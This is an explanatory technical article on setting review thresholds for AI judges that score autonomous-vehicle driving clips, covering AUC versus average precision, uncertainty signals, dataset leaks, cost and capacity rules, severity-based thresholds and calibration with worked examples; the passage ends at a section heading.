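It is hard to predict how well DriveJudge would rank a robotaxi fleet's clips. The rules had already marked down every test sample. This makes the sound samples unusually hard to judge, because many show an odd manoeuvre made for a good reason. It also excludes faults that break none of the rules, and probably puts the fixed rules at a disadvantage, since samples that all score badly are harder for them to separate. The judge also receives a bird's-eye drawing of lanes and nearby objects, and if the drawing misplaces a cyclist, the rule checks will measure the wrong gap. The researchers cut an average of about three samples from each labelled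 stretch of driving, so the 1,083 samples may hold less independent evidence than their number suggests.

Prevalence makes an even bigger difference to the queue. Suppose that, among 1,000 samples like those in the test, a threshold sends 100 faulty and 100 sound ones to review. Half the queue is faulty, and the catch rate is 43%. In the batch with five faulty clips in 1,000, a judge with the same catch rate and false-alarm rate would send about 132 clips to review, of which about two would be faulty. Average precision on a test set rich in faults is therefore a poor guide to how many sound clips reviewers will have to watch. The AUC applies better to a new batch, provided that its faulty and sound clips are similar in kind to those in the test set.

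Some driving judges compare two possible paths through the same scene, which is a different skill from scoring a single clip. Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, trained a model to pick the path preferred by an expert, who was the paper's main author. The model agreed with the expert on 76% of pairs. One path in each pair was the human driver's, and the expert preferred it in 912 of the 1,166 test pairs, so a judge that could recognise the human's path and always picked it would have agreed on 78%. Even perfect agreement on pairs would not justify a threshold, because it would not show that a bad path in one scene scores worse than a good path in another.

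### Does uncertainty reveal mistakes?

A judge that often gives wrong verdicts might still be useful if it is less certain when it is wrong, because people could then check only the uncertain verdicts. *Video VLMs as Judges on Waymo's E2E Driving Set*, the April 2026 walkthrough, tested this by having three small open models choose the type of scene, such as a construction zone or a cyclist, from ten options. The test used 50 eight-second clips, five of each type, with the views from eight cameras tiled into a single video. The labels do not indicate whether the car drove well, so the results are only indirect evidence about finding faults.

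The table shows each judge's average entropy for right and wrong answers. A positive gap means that the judge was less certain when it was wrong. The last column gives the same comparison with entropy averaged over eight wordings of the question.

| Judge | Right answers | Entropy when right (bits) | Entropy when wrong (bits) | Gap | Gap with eight wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason 2 (2B) | 10 of 50 | 1.44 | 1.77 | +0.33 | +0.24 |
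| Video-LLaVA (7B) | 5 of 50 | 0.35 | 0.38 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Molmo2 (8B) | 7 of 50 | 1.35 | 1.19 | −0.17 | +0.11 |

Random guessing would get five right on average. It would get ten or more right about 2.5% of the time, so Cosmos's result was probably not due to chance. It would get seven or more right almost a quarter of the time. Video-LLaVA answered "Intersections" for every clip, with an average probability of 95%.

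Cosmos is the only judge whose uncertainty looks useful, and even that evidence is thin. Its average uncertainty for right answers comes from ten clips. The walkthrough gives no confidence intervals, and its author calls the size of the gap suggestive. Fifty clips are too few to tell whether Molmo2's uncertainty is helpful or misleading, since its gap is negative with one wording and positive with eight. Disagreement between the wordings didn't help for any of the judges, with gaps between −0.03 and +0.01.

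The author still proposes a set of routes for clips, using Cosmos as the main source of uncertainty and the other two judges as a cross-check.

| Route | Condition |
|---|---|
| Accept the label automatically | Low average entropy, and all three judges agree |
| Ordinary human review | High average entropy, or the judges disagree |
| Check of the prompt, plus a senior reviewer | The answer changes with the wording |
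| Possible new type of scene | High average entropy, no confident judge, and probability spread almost evenly over the options |

Separating the reasons for review is a good idea because a badly worded prompt and a new type of scene need different people to handle them. But the three judges did not agree on the right answer for any of the 50 clips, so any label the automatic route accepted would have been wrong. A clip with high entropy can also meet the conditions for both ordinary review and a possible new scene, so a team would have to decide which takes priority. The author recommends testing agreement between the judges on at least 500 clips before relying on it.

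The results of a larger study are no more encouraging. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models of up to about 10 billion parameters on 1,000 questions based on French driving-theory tests. Its uncertainty score combines entropy with a measure of how much the important parts of the image contribute to the answer. The AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones ranged from 0.490 to 0.566, while random scores would usually give an AUC within about 0.036 of 0.5. DriveFusionQA, a model fine-tuned on driving questions, had the lowest AUC even though its stated probabilities matched its actual accuracy more closely than the other models' did.

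The models did better on 1,117 questions about objects in nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. Qwen3.5 had the best AUC, 0.670. Adding artificial glare to the images lowered it to 0.600, and lowered LLaVA-OneVision's from 0.647 to 0.521. Low sun is common on real roads, so a team should measure AUC separately on clips with glare.

### A usable ranking with a bad cut

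Conversely, a judge can rank items fairly well but look useless because the threshold is badly placed. Towards Data Science's *DiffuJudge-AV* describes a test of judges that grade answers about driving clips. The questions come from LingoQA, Wayve's collection of four-second clips with questions and answers. In one example, a model is asked whether cars are parked at the side of the road and answers that it doesn't know. The judge marks the answer from 1 to 5, and a mark of 2 or less counts as a failure.

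A Claude judge that received only text had a correlation of 0.753 with the reference marks but caught only 2% of the failures. With three frames from the clip, it caught 94% of them, and 45% of the answers it flagged were failures. Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters, received one frame and caught 100% of the failures, and 43% of the answers it flagged were failures.

The article's explanation is that the text-only judge avoided the ends of the scale. Its marks ran from about 1.3 to 3.5, and hardly any bad answer got a 2 or lower. The article treats this judge as unfit for safety review, which is right if the threshold has to stay at 2, but a team may be able to set its own. The rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the marks, was 0.702 for Claude without frames and 0.703 with them. If the order is about equally good, a threshold of 2.8, say, might have caught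 far more failures. It might also have flagged many sound answers, because about 80% of the judge's individual marks were a 3 and no threshold can separate ties. An AUC for failures would help show how well the marks separate bad answers from sound ones, but the article does not report one. The comparison between judging with and without frames is also rough, because the text-only test had 200 items and the tests with frames had 100.

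The claim that frames make the difference is weaker than it looks, because the reference marks come from another model, Lingo-Judge, that apparently works from text alone. According to its code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, Lingo-Judge is a text classifier that receives only the question, the reference answers and the answer under test. A judge could therefore match its marks perfectly without seeing the clip. A group of open text-only models was slightly better at finding failures than InternVL2, which was given a frame. The group's F1 score, which combines precision and catch rate, was 0.526, compared with 0.511 for InternVL2.

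The article's choice of Qwen as the best judge also rests partly on a reported F1 of 0.712, which is inconsistent with the reported precision of 0.43 and catch rate of 1.00. Those figures give an F1 of 0.60, and reaching 0.712 at that catch rate would require a precision of about 0.55. If 0.60 is correct, Qwen finds failures about as well as Claude with frames (F1 of 0.612), and its only advantage is that it better matches the marks across the whole scale.

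DiffuJudge-AV estimates uncertainty by marking each answer about 22 times while changing things that should not matter, such as the wording of the marking guide or the order of the frames. It then calculates an interval that should contain the reference mark at least 90% of the time. An answer with a narrow interval would need no human review. The intervals contained the reference mark in 95% to 100% of cases, but their average width was 3.5 to 4.5 points on a five-point scale, so almost every answer would still go to a person.

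In the repeated marking, Qwen's average mark shifted by 0.44 points when the marks changed from numbers to Roman numerals or letters. A team should settle the score format before it tests a threshold, because a threshold of 2 could send a different set of clips to review once the format changes.

### Good results for the wrong reason

A score can also look accurate in a test because it reflects something other than the driving. In the first version of the Waymo test, a title bar on every frame showed the name of the scene type. Cosmos got 62% of the answers right and Video-LLaVA 70%. After the author removed the title bar, they got 20% and 10%. The author then checked the file names, frame counts and metadata for similar leaks and found none.

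Pavuluri and colleagues found a less obvious leak in their August 2026 study of clip triage. They wanted a score that needs no labels. V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, turns each short piece of a clip into a list of 1,024 numbers. They trained a small network on nuScenes footage to predict those numbers from a copy with half the picture blanked out. They expected unusual events to be harder to predict, so the clips with large prediction errors would be the ones worth reviewing.

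On a test set of 64 clips, half of them worth reviewing, the score reached an average precision of 0.89, against 0.50 by chance. But all 32 routine clips came from nuScenes, while 22 of the 32 review-worthy ones came from two other collections, Waymo's and BDD100K. The network had learned what nuScenes footage looks like and gave higher scores to other footage. The score distinguished clips from different collections with an AUC of 0.965.

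The researchers then scored 83 clips that all came from nuScenes. Two annotators had marked 20 of them as worth reviewing. Average precision fell to 0.29, compared with 0.24 expected by chance. Training on five times as much footage made no real difference. An untrained version of the network, with random weights, scored 0.30.

V-JEPA 2's output still contained the information that reviewers needed. A simple classifier, trained on that output for 437 labelled nuScenes clips from other scenes, reached an average precision of 0.50. Six of its ten highest-scoring clips were worth reviewing, compared with three for the prediction error. As in DriveJudge, the improvement came from training on labels.

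This study also includes a real case in which the two ranking measures lead to different conclusions. Another label-free score, based on how far a clip lies from its nearest neighbours, had an AUC of 0.629, close to the trained classifier's 0.663. But its average precision was only 0.30, and just two of its top ten clips were worth reviewing. Reviewers with time for ten clips would strongly prefer the classifier, though the choice might matter much less if they could watch half the footage.

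With only 20 review-worthy clips, these figures are rough. Random scores would usually give an AUC between about 0.35 and 0.65, so even the trained classifier is only just outside that range. The researchers concluded that the prediction error is no better than chance, which may slightly understate its value. On the larger set of 437 clips, its AUC was 0.624 and its average precision was 0.32, compared with 0.21 by chance. This suggests that it can rank clips weakly, though it did not help at the top of the list, where two of the first ten clips were worth reviewing. The annotators were also looking for more than driving faults, since an unexpected event can be worth reviewing even if the car handles it well.

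A company could easily repeat the mistake by taking its faulty clips from incident reports and its sound clips from routine logs. If incident clips are longer, or mostly come from one city, a judge can separate the two groups without detecting any faults.

### Checks before setting a threshold

The test set should contain faulty and sound clips from the same cars, cameras, cities and weeks, as Pavuluri and colleagues recommend. A team can also take the sound clips alone and measure how well the fault score predicts which source each came from. An AUC far from 0.5 means the score partly reflects the source, and the team should correct this or at least allow for it.

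The labelled clips also have to cover the whole range of scores. *nuReasoning* (2026) built a collection of about 20,000 clips of rare driving situations by scoring candidates from 1 to 10 and having experts check only those that scored 5 or higher. The experts confirmed 81.72% of these as significant rare events. That is good precision for a review queue, but the catch rate is unknown because the experts did not check the clips below 5. In the finished collection, 81.3% of the clips scored 5 or 6, so there may well be other rare events just below the cutoff. Missing them matters little when building a collection, but a team looking for faults needs to label some low-scoring clips as well.

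On such a test set, the fault score should clearly beat chance on both AUC and average precision. It should also beat signals the team already has, such as hard braking or clip length. If a braking sensor ranks the clips equally well, the video judge adds cost without reducing missed faults, unless the two find different faults.

A judge can have a good overall AUC even if its score does not separate good driving from bad within any one kind of clip. Suppose half of a fleet's clips are filmed at night, and that 4% of the night clips and 1% of the day clips are faulty. A score of 1 for every night clip and 0 for every day clip would have an AUC of about 0.65, despite containing no information about how the car drove. Calculating the AUC separately for night, day, cyclists, junctions and any other group with enough faulty clips avoids this problem. Average precision is especially risky here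 because, as McDermott and colleagues show, choosing a model by it can favour improvements in groups where positives are common over those where they are rare. A judge could therefore improve at night while still missing as many faulty clips by day.

Counting how many clips share each score is also useful. If 80% of clips have the same score, a threshold can only send all of them to review or none, so the team cannot set a workload in between. This problem is common with marks from 1 to 5, and using token probabilities as scores usually avoids it.

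Finally, someone should watch the faulty clips with the lowest scores, because almost any practical threshold will miss them. They may have a common cause that the team can fix. In the Waymo recordings, for example, cyclists were often visible only in the rear cameras for most of the clip. A judge that receives only the front view would give many of those clips a low score, however closely the car had passed the cyclist. The solution would be to add the rear cameras, because lowering the threshold enough to catch these clips would also send most of the fleet's ordinary driving to review.

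## How the threshold trades missed faults against workload

A team can estimate in advance how many clips a threshold will send to review, and how many faults it will miss, from the prevalence, the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound clips that go to review. If the judge scores N clips:

clips reviewed = N × [prevalence × catch rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate]

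faults missed = N × prevalence × (1 − catch rate)

The first product inside the brackets represents the faulty clips in the queue, and the second represents the sound ones. When faults are rare, sound clips make up nearly all the review workload.

The hours of human review depend on how long each clip takes. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that TikTok's human labellers take 35 to 80 seconds per video. A driving clip may need a closer look, so the figures below assume three minutes per clip.

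### A worked example

Suppose a judge scores 10,000 clips, of which 100 are faulty. Higher scores mean worse driving, but the scores are not probabilities. They follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 for sound clips and another with a mean of 2 for faulty clips, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.0 then catches half of the faulty clips, because half of their scores lie above their mean of 2. It also sends 2.3% of the sound clips to review, because that share of a normal distribution lies more than two standard deviations above the mean.

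| Threshold | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Clips reviewed | Hours at 3 minutes each | Faults missed | Extra reviews per further fault found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 50% | 2.3% | 275 | 14 | 50 | – |
| 1.5 | 69% | 6.7% | 731 | 37 | 31 | 24 |
| 1.0 | 84% | 15.9% | 1,655 | 83 | 16 | 62 |
| 0.5 | 93% | 30.9% | 3,148 | 157 | 7 | 163 |
| 0 | 98% | 50.0% | 5,048 | 252 | 2 | 431 |

The last column compares each row with the one above it. Lowering the threshold from 2.0 to 1.5 adds about 455 reviews and finds 19 more faults, or one for every 24 reviews. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0 adds 1,900 reviews and finds between four and five more, or one for every 431 reviews. Each additional fault takes more reviews to find because each step down adds more clips without faults and fewer with them.

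This is a good judge by published standards. Its AUC is 0.92, compared with 0.789 for the best version of DriveJudge on DriveJudge's own test set. If a judge with that lower AUC also had bell-shaped scores, finding the same 84 faults would take about 4,500 reviews instead of 1,655.

The number of clips that people must review to catch each error also depends on how common errors are. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, a stricter threshold cut the share of 300 questions that the model answered from 98.7% to 63.7%, and the error rate among its answers from 23.6% to 9.4%. The model left about 105 more questions unanswered and made 52 fewer errors, or about two unanswered questions for each error avoided. Almost a quarter of its answers were wrong under the looser threshold, so errors were easy to remove. A fleet in which one clip in 100 is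 faulty should expect to review more clips for each error it catches.

Human-driven cars provide an older example of how catching more events can require much more review. The 100-Car study recorded ordinary drivers and used simple rules on sensor readings to pick out moments for trained analysts to check on video. *Using Functional Classification to Enhance Naturalistic Driving Data Crash/Near Crash Algorithms* (Sudweeks, 2015) reports that, for each real event they found, analysts had to watch about three alerts from the rule for hard braking and acceleration, about six from the rule for closing quickly on the vehicle ahead, and about 52 from the rule for sudden swerves. The swerve rule produced 64% of all false alarms, but dropping it would have lost the 17% of safety-relevant events that no other rule picked up.

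One car produced about 65,000 of the swerve rule's 86,000 alerts, probably because of faulty equipment, and this accounted for much of the rule's heavy review workload. If nearly all of that car's alerts were false, the other cars needed only about 13 reviews per real alert. Before raising its threshold to shorten the review queue, a team should check whether most of the clips come from a single vehicle or camera.

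### Reviewing until the hours run out

A team with a fixed number of reviewers can base the threshold on the hours they have. It sorts the clips by score and reviews them from the top until time runs out. In the example, reviewers with 14 hours reach the 275th clip, which amounts to a threshold of 2.0. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends this kind of limit when nobody can assign a precise penalty to passing a case to a person and the bottleneck is how quickly people can process such cases.

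This capacity rule needs only a ranking. If the judge doubled all its scores, the same 275 clips would still be at the top. The rule also handles ties, which a threshold alone cannot split. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the best strategy under a fixed capacity is to rank cases by expected loss, cut the list, and choose at random among any that fall exactly on the cut. A team can therefore fill its fixed review hours even when many clips share a score, though among those clips reviewers will find faults no faster than by chance.

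The drawback is that the miss rate changes with the number of faulty clips. Suppose a bad software release triples that number to 300 out of 10,000, while reviewers still have 14 hours. The top 275 clips now include 130 faulty ones, and reviewers never see the other 170. The catch rate falls from 50% to 43%, and the number of missed faults more than triples. To the reviewers, the queue looks better than usual, because nearly half of it is faulty instead of 18%.

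A fixed threshold of 2.0 would have kept the catch rate at 50% by sending 371 clips to review, which would have taken almost five more hours. A team that uses the capacity rule can get some of this protection by recording the score of the last clip reviewed each day. In the example, that score rises from 2.0 to 2.17, which could prompt the team to bring in more reviewers.

The catch rate can fall even when the queue contains a higher share of faults. On the smaller test set, the trained classifier tested by Pavuluri and colleagues put six review-worthy clips in its top ten, which was 30% of all the review-worthy clips in that set. On their larger set of 437 clips, about 93 of them review-worthy, the top ten held seven on average. The share of review-worthy clips in the top ten therefore rose from 60% to 70%, while the catch rate fell from 30% to 7.5%.

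### Weighing a review against a miss

The alternative is to compare costs. Let r be the cost of reviewing a clip, m the extra cost of leaving a fault unseen instead of finding it, and p the probability that the clip is faulty. Sending the clip to a person costs r, whatever is in it. Leaving it out costs m if it is faulty and nothing if it is sound, which averages p × m. Review is therefore the cheaper choice when p × m is greater than r, or:

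p > r / m

If a missed fault costs as much as 100 reviews, reviewers should see every clip with more than a 1% chance of being faulty.

In the example, that cut corresponds to a raw score of 1.0. The two bell curves have the same height there, so the score is no evidence either way and the probability of a fault equals the prevalence, 1%. For any raw score s, the odds that a clip is faulty are (1/99) × e^(2s − 2). The probability of a fault is therefore 6.9% at a score of 2.0 and 0.14% at a score of 0.

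The next table adds up both costs, counting each review as 1 and each missed fault as 100.

| Threshold | Cost of reviews | Cost of misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 275 | 5,000 | 5,275 |
| 1.5 | 731 | 3,085 | 3,816 |
| 1.0 | 1,655 | 1,587 | 3,241 |
| 0.5 | 3,148 | 668 | 3,816 |
| 0 | 5,048 | 228 | 5,275 |

If one missed fault counts as much as 100 reviews, reviewing every clip and reviewing none both have a total equivalent to 10,000 reviews. The total is lowest at a threshold of 1.0, where finding one more fault takes about 100 reviews. Above that threshold, the team misses faults that it could find with fewer than 100 reviews each.

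The rule goes back to *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which describes when a recognition system should reject a case instead of classifying it. In the general form given by Franc and colleagues, the system declines to answer when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the loss from declining. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states the underlying principle of choosing the option with the lowest expected loss given the probabilities.

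Under Chow's rule, which cases go to human review depends on what the system may decide alone. TikTok's labelling system accepts confident verdicts in both directions and sends the cases in between to people. This makes sense because its labels mainly serve to train other models and to measure how common each kind of violation is, so a confident "violation" label can be used without review. A faulty driving clip still needs a person to diagnose it, so the judge can act alone only when it leaves a clip out of review, and Chow's rule becomes a single threshold on the fault score.

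The cost rule and the capacity rule also move the threshold in opposite directions when the number of faulty clips triples. The same raw score then implies a higher probability of a fault. Under the cost rule, a judge whose probabilities reflect the change would reach the 1% cutoff at a raw score of 0.44 instead of 1.0. It would send about 3,480 clips to review instead of 1,655, which can require 174 hours of review from a team that has 83. The capacity rule raises the threshold, even though more low-scoring clips are now worth watching.

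The judge's running cost doesn't affect the choice of threshold, because the judge scores every clip anyway, but it can determine whether a judge is worth having. Chen and colleagues put the cost of labelling a video at 34% to 51% of the human cost with a commercial model, and 6.8% with a model on their own machines. For clickbait, the system saves 52% of human labour, and they calculate that a commercial model would cut total cost by 25% to 34%. That range follows from counting the model's cost only for the videos it settles without human review. If TikTok had to pay for the model on every video, the saving would shrink to between 1% and 18%. For sexually suggestive videos, where the system saves 27% of human labour, a commercial model would then cost more than it saves.

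### Putting a price on a missed fault

The cost rule assumes that a team can state both costs, that all misses cost the same, and that a review always finds the fault. Reviewers overlook faults, which makes each review worth less. If they found only 80% of the faults in the clips they reviewed, the 1% threshold would rise to 1.25%. The rule also needs accurate probabilities, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors.

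Missed faults and reviews are hard to weigh against each other because, as Franc and colleagues point out, their consequences may be measured in different units. A review takes minutes of someone's time, whereas a missed fault might lead to an injury, a recall or nothing at all. Even if a team never states how many reviews a missed fault is worth, its choice of threshold implies a number. At a threshold of 2.0, the last clip sent to review has a 6.9% chance of being faulty, which implies that a missed fault is worth about 14 reviews, or 43 minutes of work. At a threshold of 0, the implied value is more than 730 reviews, or about 37 hours. A safety manager who can't put an exact value on a missed near miss with a cyclist may still be sure that it is worth more than 43 minutes of review.

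The ratio doesn't have to be exact either. If the true ratio is 100 and a team guesses 37, it will choose a threshold of about 1.5, and its total cost will be 18% above the minimum. Guessing 270 gives a threshold of about 0.5 and the same 18% increase. An error of almost a factor of three is therefore tolerable in this example, but guessing 14 would raise the total cost by 63%.

Some companies set the threshold by limiting the miss rate. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that screens images at Pinterest for low quality after simpler models have dealt with the easy cases. It passes items that score below a threshold and sends the rest to people. Pinterest chooses the threshold to meet a target miss rate, which is the share of low-quality items that the model passes. In production, the system passes 42% of items without review and misses an estimated 13.2% of the low-quality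 ones. The system it replaced passed 20.5% and had a slightly higher miss rate.

With such a limit, any improvement in the judge directly reduces the review work. In offline tests with a limit of 10%, the model could pass 10.8% of items before training and 46.9% after it. In the driving example, a 10% limit would mean reviewing about 2,430 clips, which implies that avoiding one missed fault is worth about 175 reviews. A team that sets a limit is still weighing missed faults against reviews, but it may find the limit easier to discuss than that ratio.

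A team that sets a limit on missed faults has to specify whether it is a percentage of the faulty clips or of the clips that nobody reviews. At a threshold of 1.0, the judge misses 16% of the faulty clips, but only 0.19% of the unreviewed clips are faulty. A team could meet a 1% limit on faults among unreviewed clips without reviewing anything, because only 1% of all the clips are faulty.

### Separate thresholds by severity

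A jerky stop and a near miss with a pedestrian are both faults, but missing the second is much worse. Elkan (2001), in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, summarises work with Zadrozny that starts from the observation that, in many applications, both the probability of an error and its seriousness vary from one example to the next.

The same threshold can be a good trade for some kinds of event and a bad one for others. Sudweeks tested a classifier that dismisses likely false alarms from the swerve rule before human review. The test used 10,950 alerts, of which 620 were real: five crashes, 51 near-crashes and 564 less serious incidents. On average, the classifier dismissed 42% of the false alarms, but also 17% of the near-crashes and 17% of the less serious incidents. It saved about 42 reviews for each real event lost, which could be reasonable for minor incidents, but about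 nine of the 105 lost events were near-crashes. A team that cared only about crashes and near-crashes would save about 500 reviews for each one it lost, and might well accept that. The decision depends on how much the team values catching each kind of event, which the overall miss rate doesn't measure.

The remedy is to use a different cost, and so a different threshold, for each level of severity. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 clips show a pedestrian or cyclist close to the car's path, and that missing a fault in one of these costs as much as 550 reviews. In the other 9,000 clips, a miss costs as much as 50 reviews. If 1% of the clips in each group are faulty, the average cost of a miss is still 100 reviews. The cost rule then sets the threshold at a 0.18% chance of a fault for the riskier clips and 2% for the others, which correspond to raw scores of 0.14 and 1.35.

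| Thresholds | Clips reviewed | Serious faults missed (of 10) | Minor faults missed (of 90) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 for all clips | 1,655 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 3,241 |
| 0.14 for riskier clips, 1.35 for the others | 1,301 | 0.3 | 23.3 | 2,638 |

With two thresholds, the team reviews about a fifth fewer clips and misses far fewer serious faults, but it misses nine additional minor faults.

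The scheme depends on sorting clips by severity before anyone has watched them. If the judge misses the cyclist, it may put the clip in the low-risk group, where a raw score of 1.2 is too low to trigger review. A single threshold of 1.0 would have sent that clip to a person. Sorting clips by other information, such as the car's speed or the objects its other sensors detected, is therefore safer than relying on the judge's own description.

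Time-to-collision, the time left before impact if neither vehicle changes speed, is one candidate measure of severity. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) studied 2,031 events in which a driver-assistance system disengaged while the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time-to-collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. A severity measure that stopped at disengagement would therefore underrate most of these events.

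Some misses also matter less than others because faults recur. If one software defect appears in five clips and each has an independent 50% chance of reaching a reviewer, the chance that all five go unseen is only 3%, so missing one clip matters little. The most serious misses happen when the defect itself leads to low scores, because every clip can then be missed for the same reason. For example, a judge that estimates the gap to cyclists poorly may miss all five clips.

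### A measured example from parking

Few studies have measured this trade-off on driving footage. *Parking Space Ground Truth Test Automation by Artificial Intelligence* (Rohe, Margreiter and Mörtl, 2025) measured it on a small scale, for a service that tells drivers where they can park. Cars in the service detect gaps along the kerb with ultrasonic sensors. To test the service, engineers watch video of a drive and label each gap as a parking space or not, since a gap may be a garage exit. The researchers had a neural network label the gaps from camera images, and an engineer reviewed any gap the network labelled with less than a chosen confidence.

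Their test covered six drives totaling 26.3 minutes, with 304 gaps. An engineer needed up to 4.67 seconds per gap. The table shows how the labels improved as people checked more of them. F1 is an average over the two kinds of label.

| Gaps checked by a person | Human time | Share of driving time | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 79.2% |
| 64 | 5.0 minutes | 19% | 84.7% |
| About 99 | 7.7 minutes | 29.3% | 90% |
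| All 304 | 23.7 minutes | 90% | 100% |

Checking the least confident third of the labels raised F1 by almost 11 points, and checking the rest added only another ten. As in the worked example, each further gain took more checking, but the increase was less steep here because the network's mistakes were fairly common.

The final figure is 100% by assumption, because a person checked every gap and the researchers counted every checked label as correct. They had to correct five of their own labels, so they estimated human accuracy at about 96.9%. The tool could match that accuracy with a little over 40% less checking.

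The network was confident in some of its wrong labels, so a 70% confidence threshold left 29 of them unchecked. In one case the car had waited at a traffic light and recorded about 900 identical images, and the network labelled the gap a parking space with 92% confidence. More than half of the 24 gaps it wrongly labelled as parking involved street signs, which it had no specific means of reading. Adding sign recognition would probably remove many of these errors with less work than having people check every label below, say, 95% confidence.

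By far the largest time saving came from making each review faster. Under the old process, engineers took more than 20 hours to label a drive of nearly 30 minutes, partly because they had to find each gap by hand in slow video software. A new viewer that jumps from gap to gap cut this to about 27 minutes, even with a person labelling everything. The neural network could save at most those remaining 27 minutes. The comparison between the old and new processes is rough, because they needed different cameras and so could not use the same drive.

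Faster reviews also lower the best threshold. In the worked example, suppose that a better viewer cuts the time per clip from three minutes to one, while a missed fault is just as serious as before. Avoiding a miss now justifies 300 reviews instead of 100, so the threshold falls from 1.0 to about 0.45. The team reviews about 3,330 clips in 56 hours, instead of 1,655 in 83 hours, and finds 94 of the 100 faults instead of 84.

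## When calibration changes the choice

A judge's fault scores are calibrated if they match how often faults occur, so that about one in ten clips scoring 0.1 is faulty. Whether a team needs to calibrate the scores before setting the threshold, as is commonly advised, depends on how it chooses the threshold. The cost rule requires calibrated scores because it treats them as probabilities, but if a team simply reviews the highest-scoring clips first until its hours run out, the scores only have to rank the clips correctly.

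### Measuring calibration

Suppose a team labels 200 clips, and the judge gives them only three different scores.

| Fault score | Clips | Faulty clips | Share faulty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 150 | 6 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 30 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

A reliability diagram plots the score along the bottom and the share of faulty clips up the side. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal. Here the two lower scores lie above it, because faults are twice as common as those scores suggest, and the top score lies below it. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the diagram does not show how many cases each point represents. In this example, the leftmost point represents three-quarters of the clips.

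Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each by its number of clips:

ECE = Σ (clips in group / all clips) × |share faulty − average score|

For the table, this is (150 × 0.02 + 30 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.20) / 200 = 0.05. Real scores vary continuously, so researchers usually sort them into 10 or 15 bins of equal width. Most published figures compare confidence in a verdict with the share of verdicts that are right.

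The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where a faulty clip counts as 1 and a sound one as 0. A faulty clip that scores 0.60 adds 0.16, and a sound clip with the same score adds 0.36. The average over all 200 clips is 0.083. Replacing each score with the share of faulty clips in its group would lower this only to 0.077. The remaining 0.077 reflects the judge's limited ability to tell faulty clips from sound ones, so the Brier score measures both calibration and how well the judge separates the two. It also depends on the share of faulty clips. Giving every clip in this table, where 10% are faulty, a score of 0.10 would yield 0.09, while giving every clip a score of 0.01 in a batch with 1% faulty clips would yield 0.0099.

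### Calibration without ranking power

A judge can be well calibrated without ranking clips well, or the reverse, as two hypothetical judges show. Both score the 10,000 clips of the running example, of which 100 are faulty. The first gives every clip a 1% probability of being faulty, which matches the prevalence, so it is calibrated overall but cannot rank the clips. The second ranks every faulty clip above all the others, but its probabilities are far too high.

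| | Every clip scores 0.01 | Sound clips score 0.60, faulty clips 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.595 |
| Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.36 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Faults found in 100 reviews | 1, on average | 100 |

The useless judge scores better on both calibration measures. *CALIBER* (2026) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) both warn that a constant score can have a low ECE. This also happens in real comparisons. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) ranked 21 classifiers on tabular data using a calibration index related to ECE. A baseline that ignores its inputs and always predicts the average came first, but it finished near the bottom on log-loss, which also rewards telling cases apart.

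Vision-language models can show the same pattern. The calibration training by Xiao and colleagues slightly worsened one model's calibration on CLEVR, a set of questions about rendered shapes. The ECE of its stated confidence rose from 0.025 to 0.035, but the AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones also rose, from 0.517 to 0.797. Before this training, the model answered 92% of questions correctly and its confidence was well calibrated, but that confidence was almost no help in identifying the wrong answers.

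On driving footage, Mammen and colleagues found that the model with the best AUC was not the best calibrated. On the nuScenes questions, Qwen3.5 had the highest AUC but an ECE of 0.495, while NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 had the lowest ECE, 0.191, and the lowest AUC, 0.517. The comparison is loose because they calculated AUC from a separate uncertainty score, not from the confidence they used for ECE.

### Thresholds that need no calibration

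Most calibration corrections are strictly increasing, so they change the scores but keep the clips in the same order. They therefore don't change which clips get reviewed when the queue is limited by review hours.

The same is true if the team tunes the threshold on labelled clips. Suppose it wants a catch rate of 84%, and a raw-score threshold of 1.0 achieves this on those clips. Converting the raw scores to probabilities changes the threshold to 0.01, but the same 1,655 clips go to review. If the probabilities are badly wrong, tuning gives a different threshold, such as 0.0001, that again selects the same clips. Calibrating first would add work without changing which clips are reviewed.

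This kind of correction also cannot rank answers that all have the same confidence. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL answered 2,000 questions about images with a confidence of about 0.999 every time and was right 55.6% of the time. Lowering every confidence to 0.556 would bring the ECE to zero but leave all the answers tied.

Retraining the judge, by contrast, can change the order in which it ranks clips. Xiao and colleagues' training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average AUC across 13 benchmarks from 0.524 to 0.763. A team that retrains its judge therefore has to choose the threshold again, whichever rule it uses.

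### Two calibration errors at a 1% threshold

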